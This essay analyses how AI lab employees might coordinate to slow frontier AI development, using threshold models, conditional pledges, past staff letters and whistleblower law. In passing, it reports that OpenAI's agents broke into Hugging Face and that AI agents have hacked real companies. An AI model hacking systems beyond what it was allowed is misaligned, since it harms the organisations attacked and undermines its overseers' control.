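At Los Alamos he soon doubted that this reason still held, but he kept working, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its project long before. He decided that his "presence there was no longer justified", as he puts it in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study, and went back to England.

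Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, according to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*. The others finished the bomb even though the race with Germany was over. Rotblat gave some of their reasons in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). Some wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

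Rotblat's departure had little immediate effect. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a history blog, security officers accused him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The project therefore lost one physicist's work, but he could not warn his colleagues. His influence came later, through decades of work against nuclear weapons. For that work, he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, an organization of scientists he helped to found.

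The AI race has not reached the same point, since the rival labs haven't stopped. But an employee who stays because of a careless competitor or the Chinese government is relying on a claim about someone else, which can become false without anything changing in the employee's own work. By then they may have new reasons to stay, as Rotblat's colleagues did. Employees can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave.

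### What should change a person's mind

The evidence should be something the employee can actually observe:

| What to watch | A reason to leave | A reason to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | They accept a binding limit and the lab still races | A less careful lab would clearly gain from the departure |
| Safety results | They stay secret or mainly speed up products | Other labs use them |
| Replacements | The lab can't fill vacancies in the person's capability team | When safety colleagues leave, nobody continues their work |
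| Influence | A year of objections changes no decision | An objection delays a launch or a training run |
| Speech | The lab punishes staff for asking everyone to slow down | Staff can ask for this in public and keep their jobs |
| A common rule | The lab fights terms it once said it would accept | The lab accepts terms that favor a rival |
| Staff at other labs | Many would leave on the same conditions | Most would carry on regardless |

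How much weight these signs deserve depends on the job. A capability researcher who is hard to replace should leave, or move to safety work, on weaker evidence than a safety researcher whose results every lab uses. Moving within the company can be a good first step, because the person stops directly speeding up AI development but keeps their access and relationships. After Anthropic's transfers in November, asking for such a move shouldn't seem strange.

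It is usually easier to resign later than to get the job back, which is a reason to wait if important evidence will arrive soon. For the easily replaceable capability researcher in the example, six more months would add about 0.0004 percentage points of risk, which they could offset by raising the chance of Gan's common rule by less than one in 100,000. For the researcher at the high end of the range, the same six months would add more than 0.06 points, and offsetting that would require raising the chance by about one in 1,000. Either way, the wait should have an end date, because someone waiting for certainty about a rival can always find a reason to keep waiting.

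## How employees of rival labs can act together

An employee who would speak out or stop work only if enough others did may wait indefinitely, because colleagues may be waiting for the same reason. Staff at rival labs therefore face much the same problem as their employers. Many would like everyone to slow down, but anyone who acts alone risks their career and changes little.

### When everyone waits for someone else

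*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The threshold depends on what the person has to gain and lose by acting. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. Similarly, a lab engineer on a work visa probably has a higher threshold than a rich early employee.

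In his example, 100 people are deciding whether to riot, but they could just as well be researchers deciding whether to sign a public letter. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to sign. Those two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

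If the one person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still sign, but nobody would sign second, so the letter would end with one name. The two groups are almost identical, yet an outsider would think the first was united and the second had a single dissenter. A lack of public protest at a lab is therefore weak evidence that its staff are content.

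Real groups are probably less fragile than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a small chance of acting too early or too late, about 3 percent on average. Small gaps between thresholds then mattered much less, because someone usually acted early and filled them. They also describe a group in which everyone would follow one leader but nobody will go first. In that group, nothing happens until someone acts on impulse, however strongly people feel.

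People can also fail to act because they don't know what others know. Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, analyzes a case that fits four researchers at four labs. Each would speak out if at least three of them did, counting herself. They form a ring, and each has talked only to the two people next to her, so she knows that three people, including herself, are willing, but knows nothing about the fourth. If the fourth were unwilling, each of her neighbors would know of only two willing people and would stay quiet. None of the four can rule this out, so they all stay quiet.

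If three of the four had all talked to one another, those three would speak out because their willingness would be common knowledge. Each would know of it, know that the others knew of it, and so on. A public statement can create common knowledge among a thousand people at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July 2026 statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

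Employees of Google and OpenAI had tried something similar that February, when the Pentagon was pressing both companies to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. In a letter, they accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports. Engadget counted more than 450 verified signers, almost 400 of them from Google. About half withheld their names. OpenAI still announced its deal for classified networks soon afterward. The signers had objected to mass surveillance and autonomous killing, not to all military work, so the deal alone doesn't show that they failed.

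### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

Common knowledge helps people who are already willing to be named, but somebody still has to sign first. An assurance contract removes the risk of being first. In Marginal Revolution's *Assurance Contracts* (2005), the economist Alex Tabarrok explained the idea using the example of paying for a lighthouse. Each person agrees to contribute if and only if enough others do, and everyone gets their money back if too few agree.

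Granovetter's broken chain can be fixed with a pledge that takes effect, and publishes its signers' names, only once three of the 100 researchers have signed. The person with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 can all sign safely, because each will have two companions. Once their names are published, the person with threshold 3 will sign, and the rest will follow. A trigger of two would fail because it would guarantee each signer only one companion, so only the person with threshold 0 would sign. The trigger has to be high enough to protect the people it is meant to recruit, but low enough that enough of them will sign to reach it.

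*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) studies a version for opinions instead of money. An administrator keeps the signatures private, publishes all the names together if enough people sign, and otherwise publishes none. A survey could show how many people agree, but it wouldn't produce a group willing to say so in public.

In Cashman's model, such a contract does better than an open letter when the protection from being exposed in a small group outweighs the trouble of signing. It also needs a core of people who will sign whatever others do. The advantage can be modest. In one example, people join the contract once conditions reach 0.618 on a scale of favorability, compared with 0.643 for an open letter.

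A dishonest organizer could leak the names, and some signers could disown the statement as soon as it appears. If 500 names are enough to keep everyone safe and up to a fifth of the signers might back out, the organizers should wait for 625 signatures before publishing.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea to stopping work. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. The paper leaves both numbers open. Signers could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety projects. One inspiration was biologists' decision to halt research toward "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

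Signers' names would stay secret until the pledge took effect, but a website would show running totals for each lab, with the labs' names disguised. Cashman's ideal contract would hide the totals too, because a visible campaign warns employers. But published totals would let signers prepare and show the public how many researchers are willing to make sacrifices for a slowdown. The organizers would also have to check that signers work at a lab, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do that through a work email address.

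### The July 2026 statement

More than a thousand lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

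The launch-day list that akrolsmir saved had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The website soon showed 1,171, and the total reached 1,273 by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). It was 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Most of the signers had therefore joined by the first day, and few had to take a public position alone.

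Anthropic's signers included Amodei, Kaplan and several other founders. OpenAI's included Pachocki and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Google DeepMind's included Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned.

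Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the open letter on the day Mark Zuckerberg attacked rivals' talk of "doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that xAI was conspicuously missing at the launch, but Le360 listed it among the signers' employers two days later. Le360's list doesn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

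Mowshowitz also quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google AI staff | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people who don't do research, so the share of researchers who signed could be much higher. Still, the totals suggest that most employees of even the most worried lab didn't sign.

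The signers didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They named no speed limit, no deadline and no event that should trigger a slowdown, and they didn't promise to do anything themselves if the government ignored them. They also left out the word "extinction". Nate Soares called the result "softpedaling". He argued that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of today's security failures while signers think of AI that replaces humanity. He added that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

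The statement's vagueness helped the organizers get more signatures, but it left unclear whether the signers would agree on when to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, estimates a roughly 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Dean Ball of OpenAI envisions a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. All three can support building the tools, and the statement made it common knowledge that people at rival labs want the option to slow down.

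### What came afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The day after it came out, according to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had talked to the White House about the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. In August, Senator Sanders cited the signers' warning in a letter in which he demanded an immediate pause. In September, Amodei published his plan for pacing and six executives signed the White House Accord. OpenAI and Anthropic published more detailed proposals in November.

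These events came after the statement, but most of them have other plausible causes. In June, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause, so Amodei didn't need his staff to persuade him. Nolan suggested in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training partly in response to the letter. But Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's pause, and both companies had security problems to fix. The accord contains no speed limit, as one would expect if the statement had little influence on the White House.

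The best evidence of a narrower effect is that Sanders used the statement to argue that the companies' own scientists wanted a way to pause. The statement also gave staff a text they could cite without revealing anything confidential. Axios reports that Pachocki went further in early September, writing that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He might have written that without the statement, but he was no longer the only senior person at a lab saying such things in public.

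Some critics doubt that the signers really want to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes these critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. That criticism applies more to executives than to the engineers who signed, but many of those engineers own shares. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signers and found that they "don't want a pause", only the ability to slow down later with support from a third party.

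### Why OpenAI's staff won in 2023

Lab employees have once forced their company to reverse a major decision. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. About 500 had signed by that morning, and within a day or so more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had. Sutskever signed too, although he was on the board that had fired Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

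The threat worked for several reasons. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, so signers risked little. Nearly the whole company signed, so the board faced losing almost all its staff. The staff wanted one specific decision that a few people could make overnight. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt.

Seven months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to:

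- stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risks,
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization,
- support a culture of open criticism,
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Most of the signers had already left their companies, so they could not threaten to quit. According to the Platformer article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying*, companies usually respond to idealistic staff who speak out by dissolving their team and announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. But the signers' requests were easy to grant and easy to write into law. OpenAI had already stopped enforcing its non-disparagement agreements in May, and California passed protections for some AI whistleblowers the following year.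 The letter probably helped put the issue on the agenda, though the scandal over OpenAI's contracts had drawn attention to it first.

| Campaign | Signers | What they threatened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | To move to Microsoft | Altman returned within days |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 current and former staff | Nothing | Some of its ideas became law |
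| Military AI letter, February 2026 | More than 450 at Google and OpenAI | Nothing | OpenAI made a Pentagon deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,300 at many labs | Nothing | Leaders proposed limits, but none binds every lab |

### Could staff use the same threat to slow AI down?

In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft and continue the same work there. If they made that threat to get a slowdown, carrying it out would just move their skills to a rival. They would have to threaten to stop the work, with no other employer ready to pay them, and winning could reduce the value of their shares. One company's board also can't slow the whole industry, so a walkout would need a demand that a single lab could meet, such as a commitment to stop once every rival has signed the same commitment.

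A walkout can succeed with less than 90 percent of the staff, because a lab depends heavily on a few people who know how to carry out its largest training runs. But even a successful walkout would gain little time by itself. Suppose a three-month walkout halved the pace of research at all three labs in Gan's model, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent. The resulting delay of about six weeks would lower the risk to roughly 72 percent. Most of the benefit would have to come from what companies or governments agreed to because of the walkout.

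Shares and visas raise many people's thresholds for joining. Someone with $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $3 million if they lost their job after one year. Staff on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, less time than a walkout of several months would last. According to the proposal for a conditional pledge, about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, though some have since become permanent residents or citizens. A fund for lost wages and legal help would lower thresholds and could increase turnout more than a better-written pledge would.

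Rivals could gain from a walkout. The pledge therefore requires signers at every frontier lab, but that could let staff at the least worried lab block the walkout by not signing. A commenter on the proposal estimated that labs they didn't trust were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need xAI's staff as well. Researchers at Chinese labs might face punishment far worse than losing a job. A walkout at American labs wouldn't need Chinese signers if it were shorter than the American lead, but it would use up some of that lead.

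**Automation** weakens the threat of a walkout over time. Suppose half the researchers walk out and the other half can't cover for them. If AI agents can do 20 percent of the lab's research without help, the lab loses 40 percent of its output. If agents can do 80 percent, it loses only 10 percent. The losses would be larger for as long as agents need people to direct them. But if OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, its staff may have less than a year and a half in which a walkout would still halt much of the research.

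Some people think waiting for a joint pledge is a mistake. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in August that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier lab. He thinks the situation has become so dangerous that researchers should stop even if no one joins them, and that each one who stops makes it easier for others to follow. In Granovetter's terms, he wants more people with a threshold of 0. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree but wrote that he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

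### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific protection for staff at American frontier labs. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting either of these:

- The lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
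- The lab has broken SB 53, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The employee can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large labs must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

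SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and it may not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties. A general worry that the whole race is reckless might not count as a "specific and substantial" danger. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". An employee who reported such a case under SB 53 would still have to show good reason to think it revealed a danger on the scale the law requires.

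Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. It also bars employers from controlling employees' political activity by threatening to fire them, and that activity probably includes petitioning Washington. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Employees of public companies, which have included Anthropic since November, are also protected when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could matter if a company misled investors about safety.

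Stopping work is riskier than reporting. Federal labor law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but it doesn't protect supervisors, and a walkout over danger to the public may not count as a dispute about working conditions. Someone who comes to work but refuses some tasks generally has no protection. The pledge's mildest option, doing only safety work, could therefore give employees less legal protection than walking out. Organizers should consult a labor lawyer before they word the pledge.

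Confidentiality agreements still apply outside these exceptions. Staff at different labs can discuss whether they would sign a pledge, but they can't compare confidential test results to decide whether the danger justifies it. They have to rely on what their companies or outside evaluators publish.

### Pressing inside the company or going public

Employees have the strongest case for working inside their lab when it can fix the problem itself. They can discuss confidential evidence with colleagues, executives can act the same day, and nobody has to win a public argument. Researchers may achieve more by jointly refusing to approve a training run until its monitoring works than by signing an open letter.

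A campaign for a joint slowdown has to be at least partly public, because legislators and people at rival labs don't see internal petitions. If Anthropic's staff privately convince Amodei that he should stop when OpenAI does, OpenAI's staff and leaders will be no more willing to stop first unless they hear about it.

Going public also involves a trade-off between gaining support and putting pressure on the companies. Executives endorsed the July statement because it required nothing of their companies, and their support probably made it safer for junior staff to sign. Outsiders would learn more about how worried the signers are from a letter demanding a halt, but many fewer people would sign it and the companies might oppose it.

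Staff can combine the two approaches. They could first ask their own leaders to state publicly, by a set date, what their lab would do if its rivals agreed to stop. If the leaders didn't answer, staff at several labs could publish the same request together, but only once enough people had signed that no small group would stand alone. Signing would demand much less of each person than a walkout, and the signatures would show how many people at each lab support a specific commitment before anyone risks a job for it.
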